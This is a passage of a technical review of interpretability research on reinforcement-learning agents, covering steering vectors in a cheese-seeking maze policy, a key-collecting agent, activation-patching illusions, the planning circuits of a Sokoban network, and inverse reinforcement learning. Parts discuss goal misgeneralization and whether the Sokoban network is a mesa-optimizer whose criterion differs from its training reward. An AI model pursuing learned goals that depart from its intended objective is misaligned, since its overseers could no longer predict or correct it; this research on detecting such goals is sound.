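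They built a top-right vector in a similar way, from the difference between a maze where the agent could reach the extreme corner and the original maze, where it couldn't. Adding this vector drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. The team suspects the vector raises the priority of going to the corner. It might instead make the network register an open path that isn't there.

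### Belief or goal?

A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. A hungry person who hears that a restaurant has moved will walk to the new address, but what they want hasn't changed.

Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its motivation. The team used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to an area, which depends on the cheese's location when there is cheese. Turner added that every motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivations, such as registering where something is. The team observed that different cheese-tracking channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, edits to channel 42 worked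 only in certain parts of the maze. This would be surprising if all 11 channels were copies of one record of the cheese's location.

Turner is right that we shouldn't expect to find a single activation that is recognizably a desire. But the distinction between beliefs and desires still matters for predicting what else the agent will do. An edit that changes only the agent's belief about where something is doesn't show why the agent values it.

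The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable planner. In the maze, the obvious response to believing there is cheese on a square is to go there. An agent with more options might respond to the same belief by fetching a tool, checking whether the cheese is there, or leaving it for later. It would be harder still to find a false belief that makes an agent "put the red balls in the blue basket". Turner agreed and said the team was more interested in how training forms motivations than in controlling agents this way.

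The evidence suggests that subtracting the cheese vector changes what the network detects. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector made cheese less attractive, it should work wherever the cheese was. A change in detection would also explain why adding the vector does little, since the network can already detect the cheese. In many mazes, subtracting the vector makes the agent behave exactly as if the cheese were gone. The paper says that the subtraction probably removes the ability to detect cheese at a location, although in a few mazes the agent behaves differently than it would without cheese.

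Poor information about the cheese might even explain some of the unedited agent's choices. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined channel 121, whose activations indicate whether the path to the cheese leads up. In mazes like those used in training, a total activation above 30 means that the path almost certainly leads up, but this is not reliable in other mazes. An agent that passes the cheese on its way to the corner may therefore be acting on wrong information about where the cheese is.

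### Experiments that could separate the two

The clearest test would use an agent that needs the same belief for opposite purposes. Suppose researchers train an agent to reach the cheese in mazes with a white border and to stay away from it in mazes with a black border. They then find a feature that tracks the cheese's location and edit it to indicate an empty square. In white-bordered mazes, the agent should approach that square whether the feature encodes a belief about the cheese or a destination. In black-bordered mazes, it should avoid the square if the feature encodes a belief and approach it if the feature encodes a destination.

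Another experiment would put cheese and a coin in the same maze and look for an edit that makes the agent choose the coin. The researchers could train probes on later layers to check that the network still locates both objects correctly, then swap the objects' positions. The agent should follow the coin to its new position if the edit has made it prefer coins, but go where the coin used to be if the edit has only pointed it to a place.

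In an agent with memory, the experimenter could also make the edit only once. An agent that expected cheese on an empty square should give up when it arrives and sees none, whereas one whose goal was to be on that square should stay.

A second reader of the blog post suggested subtracting the cheese vector at other layers. Doing this to the input picture would erase the cheese. The subtraction should also work in later layers as long as the network is still interpreting the picture, and stop working where the network has begun to plan its moves. Researchers looking for a goal feature could then concentrate on the layers after that point.

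### An agent with several kinds of target

The maze contained only one kind of object, so the network never had to represent which kind to pursue. In 2026, researchers at the University of Cape Town studied an agent that collects coloured keys to open locks on the way to a gem. In training, it always needed the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The agent was a small network with five convolutional layers, trained for about 800 million steps.

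They first put each of the four objects in turn at the same place in a simple maze. Many channels responded to all four, but at different levels. As the agent moved, the activations for different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation above 0.93. The network therefore didn't have separate channels for each kind of object, although the cheese channels might have led one to expect them.

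The team then built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without an edit, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the team added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, but it more often collected nothing when the shifts were large.

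This could mean that the network stores its current goal as the strength of an activation. It could also mean that the network ranks the objects and the shift changes the ranking, or that the activations track how much of the level remains.

Other results support the last explanation. In ordinary levels, strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and they move towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from -12.6 to -0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant makes the activations resemble those from later in a level, when the agent already has the blue key and should fetch the green one. The edit may have changed which steps the network represents as complete, not its preferences. When the researchers set the activations in some arms of the maze to zero, which is how they look after the agent has cleared an area, the agent avoided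 those arms whatever was in them.

This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Subtracting a constant should mimic an early stage, when the agent goes for the blue key, but it made the agent choose the red one. In the second convolutional layer, adding just 0.3 made the agent go to the red key 75% of the time. The researchers could not predict which shift would select which object.

An experimenter could learn more by watching what the agent does after it takes the green key. If the shift makes the network represent the blue key as collected, the agent should go on to the red key and then the gem. If the shift only makes the green key more attractive than the blue one, the agent should go back for the blue key.

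To test for a ranking, the experimenter could offer the agent every pair of objects at each size of shift. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with unedited agents. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then let each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. They fitted a score to every object for each agent, assuming Boltzmann-rational choices, in which the agent is more likely to choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore close to a consistent ranking, although their training had never required them to rank objects.

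Even so, a network could produce such a ranking without storing one. The agents tended to choose objects that shared features, especially shape, with those they had been trained to reach. A detector that responds strongly to a red cross, less to a black cross and hardly at all to a red ring would rank the three consistently. If an edit shifts the key-collecting agent's ranking, researchers would still have to check whether the edit had changed how the network recognizes the objects.

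### Abnormal activations and pushes towards an action

An edit can redirect an agent by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. In the key-collecting agent, the researchers also set single positions in a channel to chosen values, and most successful edits needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. They say these edits exploit structure in the weights and don't reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

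Mini and colleagues chose the value of +5.5 for channel 55 by trying different values on one maze. Copying activations from other mazes is safer, because the network produced them itself. The combination can still be abnormal, because the copied channels may indicate cheese on the left while the rest of the network indicates cheese on the right.

An edit can also make certain actions more likely without changing any goal. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small network to cross a grid by either an upper or a lower route, then tried to make it prefer one. They subtracted the average activations in lower-route runs from the average in upper-route runs. Adding the resulting vector hardly changed the agent's choices. The agent sees the same thing at the fork whichever way it is about to go, and the network has no memory, so its activations there are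 identical. The vector could only encode what the agent sees after it has chosen. So when this kind of edit fails, the agent may still have a preference, possibly in its weights.

They then built a vector from the gradients of the agent's action probabilities,

v = average of (G - b)∇ₕ log π(a)

where h is the list of activations, G is a score that rewards the desired route, and b is a baseline. Adding v to the activations makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, while the average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps.

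The vector may mostly make "up" more likely at the fork, after which the agent's usual behaviour takes it to the end. This could make the steered agent look as if it is competently pursuing a new goal. That effect was enough for Poupart and colleagues, who wanted to change behaviour. An experimenter looking for a goal feature should also try a grid in which the preferred route begins with a move down. The channel 55 edit is less vulnerable to this objection, because moving the edited number to another position moves the agent's destination too.

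### Normally inactive pathways

Even an edit that uses real activations can produce an effect that the network doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers copy only one direction of the activations from one run to another.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 when the target is on the right and -1 when it is on the left, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would make the agent turn right if it were positive, but it is always 0. Copying both activations from a run with the target on the right into a run with the target on the left has no effect on the agent, because the second activation stays at 0.

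Now suppose the experimenter copies only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two runs differ by √2 along v, so the edit adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the activations, which become

(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, and the agent turns right. The direction seems to encode the target's side and control the agent, but in normal operation no part of this layer does both.

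Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that searches for a direction whose value, when copied from one run to another, changes the output in a chosen way. The direction it found seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task.

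In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe such a layer. One could say that it really does contain two directions that carry the information, and that their effects normally cancel. In the example, copying along (1, -1)/√2 gives (0, -1), so the second activation changes by -1, which offsets the +1 from the other direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of useful directions that cancel exactly.

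Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't depend on settling this. They compare the effect of copying one direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the two parts contribute +1 and -1, for a total of 0.

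In a small language model judging film reviews, a direction found by distributed alignment search moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. The usual training procedure for these directions rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. So if a supposed goal feature redirects an agent more strongly than copying the whole layer does, the training procedure may have created much of the effect.

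Moving the real cheese provides a similar comparison for the cheese channels, and it redirected the agent more strongly than the edits did. Mini and colleagues also chose the channels because they tracked the cheese, and tuned only the size of the edits based on their effect. The edits are therefore unlikely to work mainly through a normally inactive pathway. For the key-collecting agent, researchers could copy a whole layer's activations from a run where it has collected the blue key into one where it hasn't, and compare the effect with that of adding a constant.

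## Reverse-engineering how a Sokoban network chooses between plans

Editing a goal feature can change where an agent goes, but it doesn't show how the network chose its original route. To learn that, researchers can try to read the selection rule from the weights, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did for much of FAR.AI's copy of the DRC in *Interpreting learned search*. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

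Each DRC layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. The team watched each channel while the agent played and labelled it by what made it active. They then examined the kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how one channel's activations at a square and its neighbours affect another channel. Finally, they edited activations and weights to check that the network changed as their labels implied.

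### Path channels

Most of the channels record future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. The team sorted the channels as follows:

| Channels | Number | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
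| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels.

Sometimes the network must store two moves for one square, such as when one box will pass through it going right and another will later leave it going down. Short-term channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels store later ones. Until the first box has passed, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square, and only a long-term channel stores "down". The suppression then ends, and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

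The network turns these paths into actions in several stages. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so a kernel copies the "box down" path into an "agent down" channel, shifted up one square. The agent-movement channels then add the agent's route to the box. Four next-action channels pick out the move planned for the agent's square, four others spread that move across the board, and the final block converts it into an action.

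To test whether path channels carry plans from one step to the next, the team replaced these channels' stored activations with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from an empty memory. This cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Replacing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

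So most of the lasting information is in the path channels. The other channels may still matter, because the network can recompute their contents from the board at every step. According to the team's notes on individual channels, fully disabling one entity channel changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

### Channels compared with probe directions

An experimenter who knows the channels' labels can redirect the agent by editing a few of them. The team tried this on 10,000 moves, counting a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action they targeted. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues instead edited activations along the directions of linear probes, and succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

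The team concludes that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe is trained to predict the agent's future moves, so it will use any activation that varies with them, even one that has no effect on them. Editing along the probe's direction changes those activations too, so part of the edit does nothing to the agent's moves.

Some of the waste may come from the probes reading both kinds of activation that each layer stores, a hidden state and a cell state. The network depends much less on the cell state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered performance by only 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

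For boxes, the advantage of editing channels is small. The error margins overlap, and the two tests used different sets of moves. The advantage is much clearer for agent movement, and it might have been even larger if the test had excluded moves where the agent pushes a box, because the agent-movement channels don't affect the action on those moves.

All four figures are also best cases. For the probes, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one of them worked. When they counted each direction separately, the success rates fell to 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent.

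### How paths start and grow

At each update, a layer computes its new cell state c and hidden state h from the old cell state c' by

c = f × c' + i × j

h = o × tanh(c)

The kernels determine f, i, j and o separately for each channel and square. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. i and o also lie in this range, so they can make an activation positive or negative. f and j lie between 0 and 1, so they act more like valves, and a j close to 0 blocks new input.

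Kernels that read the board image start paths at both ends, marking a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading up to each target. In a "box right" channel, they mark squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, because a box that reaches a target from the left must be moving right.

These kernels detect targets by their red colour, which is the only thing in the network's input that marks an empty target. Behaviour in the red-door mazes couldn't show whether the agent was looking for doors or for red things, but here the weights suggest that any red square would start a path.

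Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the paths. Linear kernels copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Turn kernels copy it into the channel for another direction. The linear weights are larger, so a path normally goes straight and turns when it can't. Negative contributions at walls, targets and the squares beside boxes stop the path running past them.

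The paper calls these kernels a transition model because they encode how a push changes a box's position. Bush and colleagues had suspected from the plans they decoded that the network searches from both ends, and the kernels show how.

The team also used this account to repair a failure. The original network solves zigzag corridors on boards up to 15×15 but fails from 16×16 upwards, however long it computes. On large boards, activations fade as they travel, and paths stop growing after 10 to 15 squares. The team multiplied the weights that carry activations forward by 1.2, and the network then solved similar levels on boards up to 25×25. The repair is good evidence for the account because the team used the account to choose which weights to change.

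### Pruning paths and selecting a winner

Extension kernels carry negative activations as well as positive ones, which lets the network abandon a path. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from a target went straight through a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. There, o became strongly negative, which made the path's activation negative too. The extension kernels carried the negative activation back towards the junction, where the path weakened and the other branch took over and connected with the path from the box.

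The team then forced the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a path's activation had fallen by more than half in a single step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term channels also receive negative activations from other mechanisms, including the one that chooses between directions. That is plausible, but it means pruning explains only about half of the sudden drops they tested in those channels.

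The network chooses between directions using a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, every short-term box channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions. Suppose each channel's new activation is 1.5 times its old one minus half of the other's. (These weights are invented for illustration.) If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The gap doubles at each step, so a small initial lead soon determines the direction. Long-term channels don't take part, so the network can keep plans for later.

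In a level with two equally good routes, down then right and right then down, both routes initially appeared in the network's activations. Within a few ticks, the "down" channel had suppressed the "right" channel at the box's square. Setting the weights between the two channels to zero left both routes active. In this network, "down" also strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks ties. The weights therefore contain a small preference for "down" over "right" that the training reward doesn't require.

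The mechanism compares directions at individual squares, separately for each box, so it doesn't need a single score for a complete solution. This may be why the team's earlier probes for the value of a plan found nothing. The 2024 study also found no correlation between the number of thinking steps a level needs and the number of positions A* examines while solving it. That is less surprising given that the network extends many paths at once, while A* examines positions one at a time.

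### When the longer path wins

The team suspected that the network selects the first path to connect a box with a target, not the shortest one. These are usually the same path, because a short path takes less time to build. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote two partly built paths into the hidden state at the start of a level. One path was 13 squares long in total and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network extended both and chose the longer one. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

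These are the same lengths as in the two-route example earlier. If a path's strength included the training penalty of 0.1 per step, the shorter path would have had an advantage of about 0.6, ignoring any walking between pushes, and should have won both times. The result instead fits the agent that races its plans. When both paths had two squares left, the longer one won because the linear kernels brought it to the target with a higher activation.

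The network's value estimate does have to account for the step penalty, because training fits that estimate to the return. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the final block probably estimates the remaining cost by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the number of active squares contributes to the value estimate, while the relative strength of their activations determines the route. Someone who decoded only the value estimate would wrongly conclude that the network selects routes by their length.

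Writing paths into the hidden state was a reasonable way to separate length from building time, and the network's own weights still determined the choice. But it may have removed a normal disadvantage of long paths. Activations fade as they spread, at least on large boards, so a path the network built over 11 squares might be weaker at its end than one built over 5. Length could then affect the choice through fading, even though no activation represents length.

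The experiment also can't rule out a small penalty for length, because the longer path arrived with a higher activation, which might have outweighed the penalty. With only one level tested, the network might also prefer the directions that the longer path happened to use. Rotating and reflecting the level could check this. A test for the length penalty could keep the last few squares of both paths the same, vary the length of the earlier part, and measure whether the activation at the end changes.

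Evidence from paths that the networks built themselves is less clear. Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route after their agent had formed a plan, and the agent switched routes in three of the five levels they tested. It should never have switched if the first path to connect always suppressed its rivals permanently. However, their agent was a different copy of the DRC, and removing the wall may have disturbed the old plan.

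FAR.AI's copy also changes its plans. In the 2024 study, it usually formed a better plan after researchers forced it to follow a poor one and then stopped intervening. They edited only the current square of the box or agent, so traces of the original plan may have remained at other squares. Still, these cases make it doubtful that a race permanently decides every choice.

### A preference or a limit of the search?

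Any network that builds its paths square by square would tend to complete short routes first, even if its training reward had no step penalty. On this view, the preference for short routes is a side effect of how the search works.

Training the same architecture without a step penalty would test whether the preference for shorter routes comes from the architecture. Bush and colleagues' copy had a step penalty a tenth as large as FAR.AI's and also took the shorter of two open routes. This is consistent with the preference coming from the architecture, but even a small penalty makes shorter routes more rewarding.

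In related agents, the speed of planning can depend on the architecture. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained recurrent Sokoban agents with different numbers of layers. At first, probes could decode fewer of the agent's future moves from a two-layer network than from a four-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few steps. Both performed almost equally well.

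A slower network can therefore finish planning while it acts. Adding layers should speed up both competing paths, so it may not change which one connects first. The extra layers could matter when the agent has to move before either path is complete.

The race might also be a good response to the training reward. *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post about FAR.AI's network, suggests that the network's greedy play could be rational because pacing to think longer uses up steps, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Pacing for one extra step to find a route that is 6 steps shorter gains 0.5 points overall, but pacing for 7 extra steps to find the same route loses 0.1. Training could therefore favour taking the first workable route, even if the network has no way to measure length. In that case, the step penalty would have shaped the search without becoming part of its criterion for choosing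 plans.

Giving the network more time could help separate these possibilities. The experimenter could let the network settle on the longer of the two prepared paths, then hold the agent still. If the network keeps comparing path lengths, it should eventually switch to the shorter path. If it only favours whichever path connects first, extra time shouldn't help, because that path has already suppressed the other.

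### What the unexplained parts could change

The paper's channel list describes the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful, but the main text says they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. The team is confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, several of which predict the next action almost perfectly. Even if that is right, the unlabelled channels could influence which path the network chooses. For example, a channel that weakened long or risky paths would be part of the search criterion even if it acted only through the path channels.

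There is some evidence that the unlabelled channels contain information about plans. The team used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the current positions of things on the board. Adding the agent's and boxes' future moves as inputs raised the average correlation from 0.16 to 0.40 for unlabelled channels and from 0.21 to 0.66 for box-movement channels.

The step penalty could also affect other parts of the network. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The team can't explain how the network determines when to switch. The team also reports in its notes that disabling one of the combined path channels makes solutions slightly longer in some levels. So the number of steps may affect the order of the network's pushes, even if length doesn't affect which route it chooses for a single box.

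The basic mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The team trained four copies of the DRC from different random starting weights and found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original by the same count. All four had similar extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. This comparison covers channels and weights, so it doesn't show whether the longer path would win in the other copies. Because the copies share an architecture, it also doesn't show whether the competition between paths comes from that architecture or from the reward.

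Labelling channels by hand would be impractical in a much larger network. In the slides for their 2026 talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest using the DRC as a test case for automated interpretability. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran a similar test. They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. On average, the teams rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best at decoding planned moves. They did worse at interventions and at explaining how plans form, both of which are needed to find a selection rule, and they missed the network's search from both ends.

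### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as the first clear example of an agentic mesa-optimizer. They contrast it with transformers that learn to perform linear regression on examples in a prompt, which other researchers had called mesa-optimizers but which hardly act as agents. They also say that the DRC's learned value function leaves out the step penalty in its training reward, a difference they consider harmless.

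*Pacing outside the box* had already called the network a mesa-optimizer, based on its behaviour. A reader asked how the team knew that the network used extra time to search rather than to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. The later analysis largely answers this question by showing that the network grows paths, abandons some and lets the others compete. These steps can all be described as feature extraction, but together they also amount to a search over routes.

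It is harder to say what the search optimizes. For comparison, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, about an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a network that spread positive activations from the start and goal of a maze and negative ones from dead ends until only the connecting path remained. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", though with a very limited range of goals. Its mazes had only one path between any two places, so the network never had to choose between workable paths.

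The DRC has to choose between workable routes. The known parts of its criterion favour routes that join a box to a target, avoid obstacles, connect early and arrive with a high activation. Calling this a "value function" is misleading because nobody has shown that path activations estimate future reward. They are closer to a search criterion, since they determine which path survives. The authors' wording has also become more cautious, going from "sort of a value function" in the slides to no mention of a value function in the revised paper's title and abstract.

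Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is reasonable under a broad definition, such as the one in the slides, where an optimizer evaluates many plans and selects the best by some standard. The network only partly meets the stricter 2019 definition, because it explicitly represents the targets but not its preference among the paths to them.

The difference from the training reward would matter most in levels where the shortest route isn't the first to connect. The level suggested earlier, with a short winding route and a longer, straighter one, might provide such a case without any editing of the hidden state. If the researchers could correctly predict from the kernels which of these levels make the agent take the longer route, they would have much stronger evidence that they had found the rule it normally uses.

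## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to network activity

Taufeeque and colleagues had to label channels by hand, read the kernels and write their own paths into the network to find out what determines which of two competing paths wins. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a record of choices, could automate some of this work. The choices can be an agent's moves, the sentences a language model writes or the firing of neurons inside a network. The inferred reward describes whatever made those choices, so a reward inferred from a network's outputs may provide little evidence about a search inside it.

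### The maximum entropy algorithm

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) presents a standard algorithm. The experimenter describes each path by a list of features f, such as the number of steps and left turns, and assumes that the path's reward is a weighted sum θ·f. The model agent takes each path with probability proportional to exp(θ·f), at least when actions have deterministic outcomes. Paths with equal rewards are then equally likely, and paths with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no further preferences.

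Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Work out how an agent with that reward would behave.
3. Compare how often this agent and the real one visit each state.
4. Adjust the reward to reduce the difference, and repeat.

Suppose an agent takes the 7-step route in the two-route level 65% of the time and the 13-step route otherwise, for an average of 9.1 steps. The only feature is the number of steps. With a weight of 0, the model agent takes each route half the time and averages 10 steps, so the algorithm lowers the weight. At -0.2 the average is 8.4 steps, which is below the agent's average. At -0.1 it matches the agent's 9.1, so the algorithm has recovered the step penalty.

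The algorithm could infer a penalty per step only because the experimenter chose steps as the feature. If the short route went through a doorway and the experimenter had chosen doorways instead, a reward of 0.62 per doorway would have fitted equally well. The algorithm also needs some variation in the agent's choices. A trained Sokoban network always takes its highest-scoring action, so it might take the short route every time. Every increase in the penalty would then improve the fit, so the experimenter would have to cap the penalty.

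Ziebart and colleagues tested the algorithm on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the driver's actual route on average, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time.

Good predictions don't show that the weights are right. If the drivers' real reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a model that matches their average features earns the same average reward, whatever the real weights are. Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent more complicated rewards. But the experimenter still has to specify the states, the actions and where each action leads.

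### Rewards inferred from a language model's outputs

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to two language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a reward model that scored toxicity. They then tried to recover this reward with maximum margin inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that scores the agent's behaviour above the alternatives by the widest possible margin.

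In the general form of the algorithm, the experimenter finds the weights that best separate the agent's average features from those of the alternatives found so far. The experimenter then generates new behaviour that scores well under these weights, adds it to the alternatives, and repeats the process until the gap between the agent's features and the alternatives' is small. In their main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues trained a linear layer to score non-toxic sentences higher than toxic ones, with a larger penalty for scoring a toxic sentence above a non-toxic one. The non-toxic sentences stood in for the trained model's outputs, and the toxic ones for its outputs before that training.

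The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. The paper's abstract reports this as up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. The team also used the recovered reward to retrain the smaller model from its starting point. This lowered its probability of toxic output on one benchmark from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training with the original reward lowered it to 6.7%.

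The recovered reward is therefore useful for producing similar behaviour, but it doesn't seem to be a criterion inside the model. The linear layer took the base model's activations as input, not those of the model trained to avoid toxicity. It also classified sentences slightly better than the reward model used in training. A faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the reward model, so the linear layer probably learned partly from the toxicity labels used to sort the sentences.

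The method also didn't identify a unique reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 reward functions for the smaller model over 60 rounds of training. They compared eight that classified sentences about equally well and found that some mainly penalized toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. They see this variation as a strength because the different rewards could reflect different human preferences. But it is a problem for anyone trying to find the model's own criterion, since at most one of the eight could be correct.

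The model may also have no criterion to find. It could avoid toxic text by making certain words less likely in certain contexts, without comparing sentences, and the algorithm would still return a reward.

Other methods that infer objectives from outputs try to make better use of the evidence. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses copies of a model saved throughout its training. A second language model proposes objectives in plain words, and the method keeps those that change predictably as training progresses. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability for each possible reward function instead of choosing one, which shows how much uncertainty remains. Neither method can distinguish internal criteria that would produce the same outputs.

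### Treating each neuron as an agent

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) wanted to infer what a brain circuit does without guessing its function in advance. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, they applied inverse reinforcement learning to the activity inside the network, treating each neuron as an agent. At each moment, one randomly chosen neuron takes an action, either firing or staying silent. Its state is the activity of all the other neurons plus any outside input, and its policy is its probability of firing in that state. All the neurons share one reward, which depends on the pattern of activity across the network.

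Chalk and colleagues assume that the neurons maximize

L = average of r(σ, x) - λ Σᵢ I(σᵢ; σ₋ᵢ, x)

Here σ lists which neurons are firing, x is the outside input and r is the reward. The second term is a coding cost. I(σᵢ; σ₋ᵢ, x) measures how much information neuron i's firing carries about the other neurons and the input, and λ sets how heavily that information is penalized. A neuron that fires at a constant rate, whatever the others do, has a coding cost of zero.

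The coding cost makes it possible to infer the reward, because without it a reward of zero everywhere would be consistent with any activity. Neurons subject to this cost would stop responding to one another if there were no reward, so any coordination between them must produce enough reward to offset its coding cost.

For a network without outside input, the reward has a closed form:

r(σ) = k Σᵢ log[p(σᵢ | σ₋ᵢ) / p(σᵢ)] + C

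p(σᵢ) is how often neuron i is in its current state (firing or silent) overall, and p(σᵢ | σ₋ᵢ) is how often it is in that state when the other neurons are as they are now. The constant C makes no difference to the choices. Chalk and colleagues give k as nλ, where n is the number of neurons, but the recordings don't reveal λ, so the scale of the reward is arbitrary.

Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. With k = 1 and C = 0, the reward is 2 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.2 for a pattern in which they agree and 2 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ -3.2 for one in which they disagree. The formula therefore assigns a higher reward to agreement.

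In their first test, Chalk and colleagues simulated 8 neurons that received an input with two possible values. The network received a reward of 1 for firing exactly 2 spikes with one input value or exactly 6 with the other, and 0 otherwise. After optimizing the network, they searched numerically for the reward that made its recorded activity most likely, because there is no closed-form solution for the reward when the network has an outside input. The inferred rewards clustered around two values, with the higher value belonging to the correct spike counts. Each neuron's response changed smoothly with the number of other neurons firing, so the rule would have been hard to guess from the individual responses alone.

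### Larger networks and altered ones

A network of n neurons that are either firing or silent has 2ⁿ possible states. Eight neurons and a two-valued input give 512 combined states, and the method needs enough data to estimate how the network behaves in them. The DRC has 96 numbers for each square, or 6,144 across the 64 playable squares. Even if each number could only be on or off, there would be about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ states.

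For larger networks, Chalk and colleagues approximated the value function with a simpler formula that has one parameter for each neuron and one for each pair of neurons. They tested this on a ring of 12 neurons. The network received a reward of 1 when 4 neighbouring neurons, and no others, were firing. In the optimized network, a block of active neurons drifted around the ring.

The approximation makes the reward ambiguous again. The formula has 12 + 66 = 78 adjustable numbers, but the reward could take a different value in each of the 4,096 states, so the fitted numbers can't determine it. Chalk and colleagues therefore had to assume that only a few states had a positive reward. With that assumption, the inferred reward matched the true one with an r² above 0.9. The assumption was correct here, since only 12 of the 4,096 states earned a reward, but researchers studying a real circuit wouldn't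 know whether it held.

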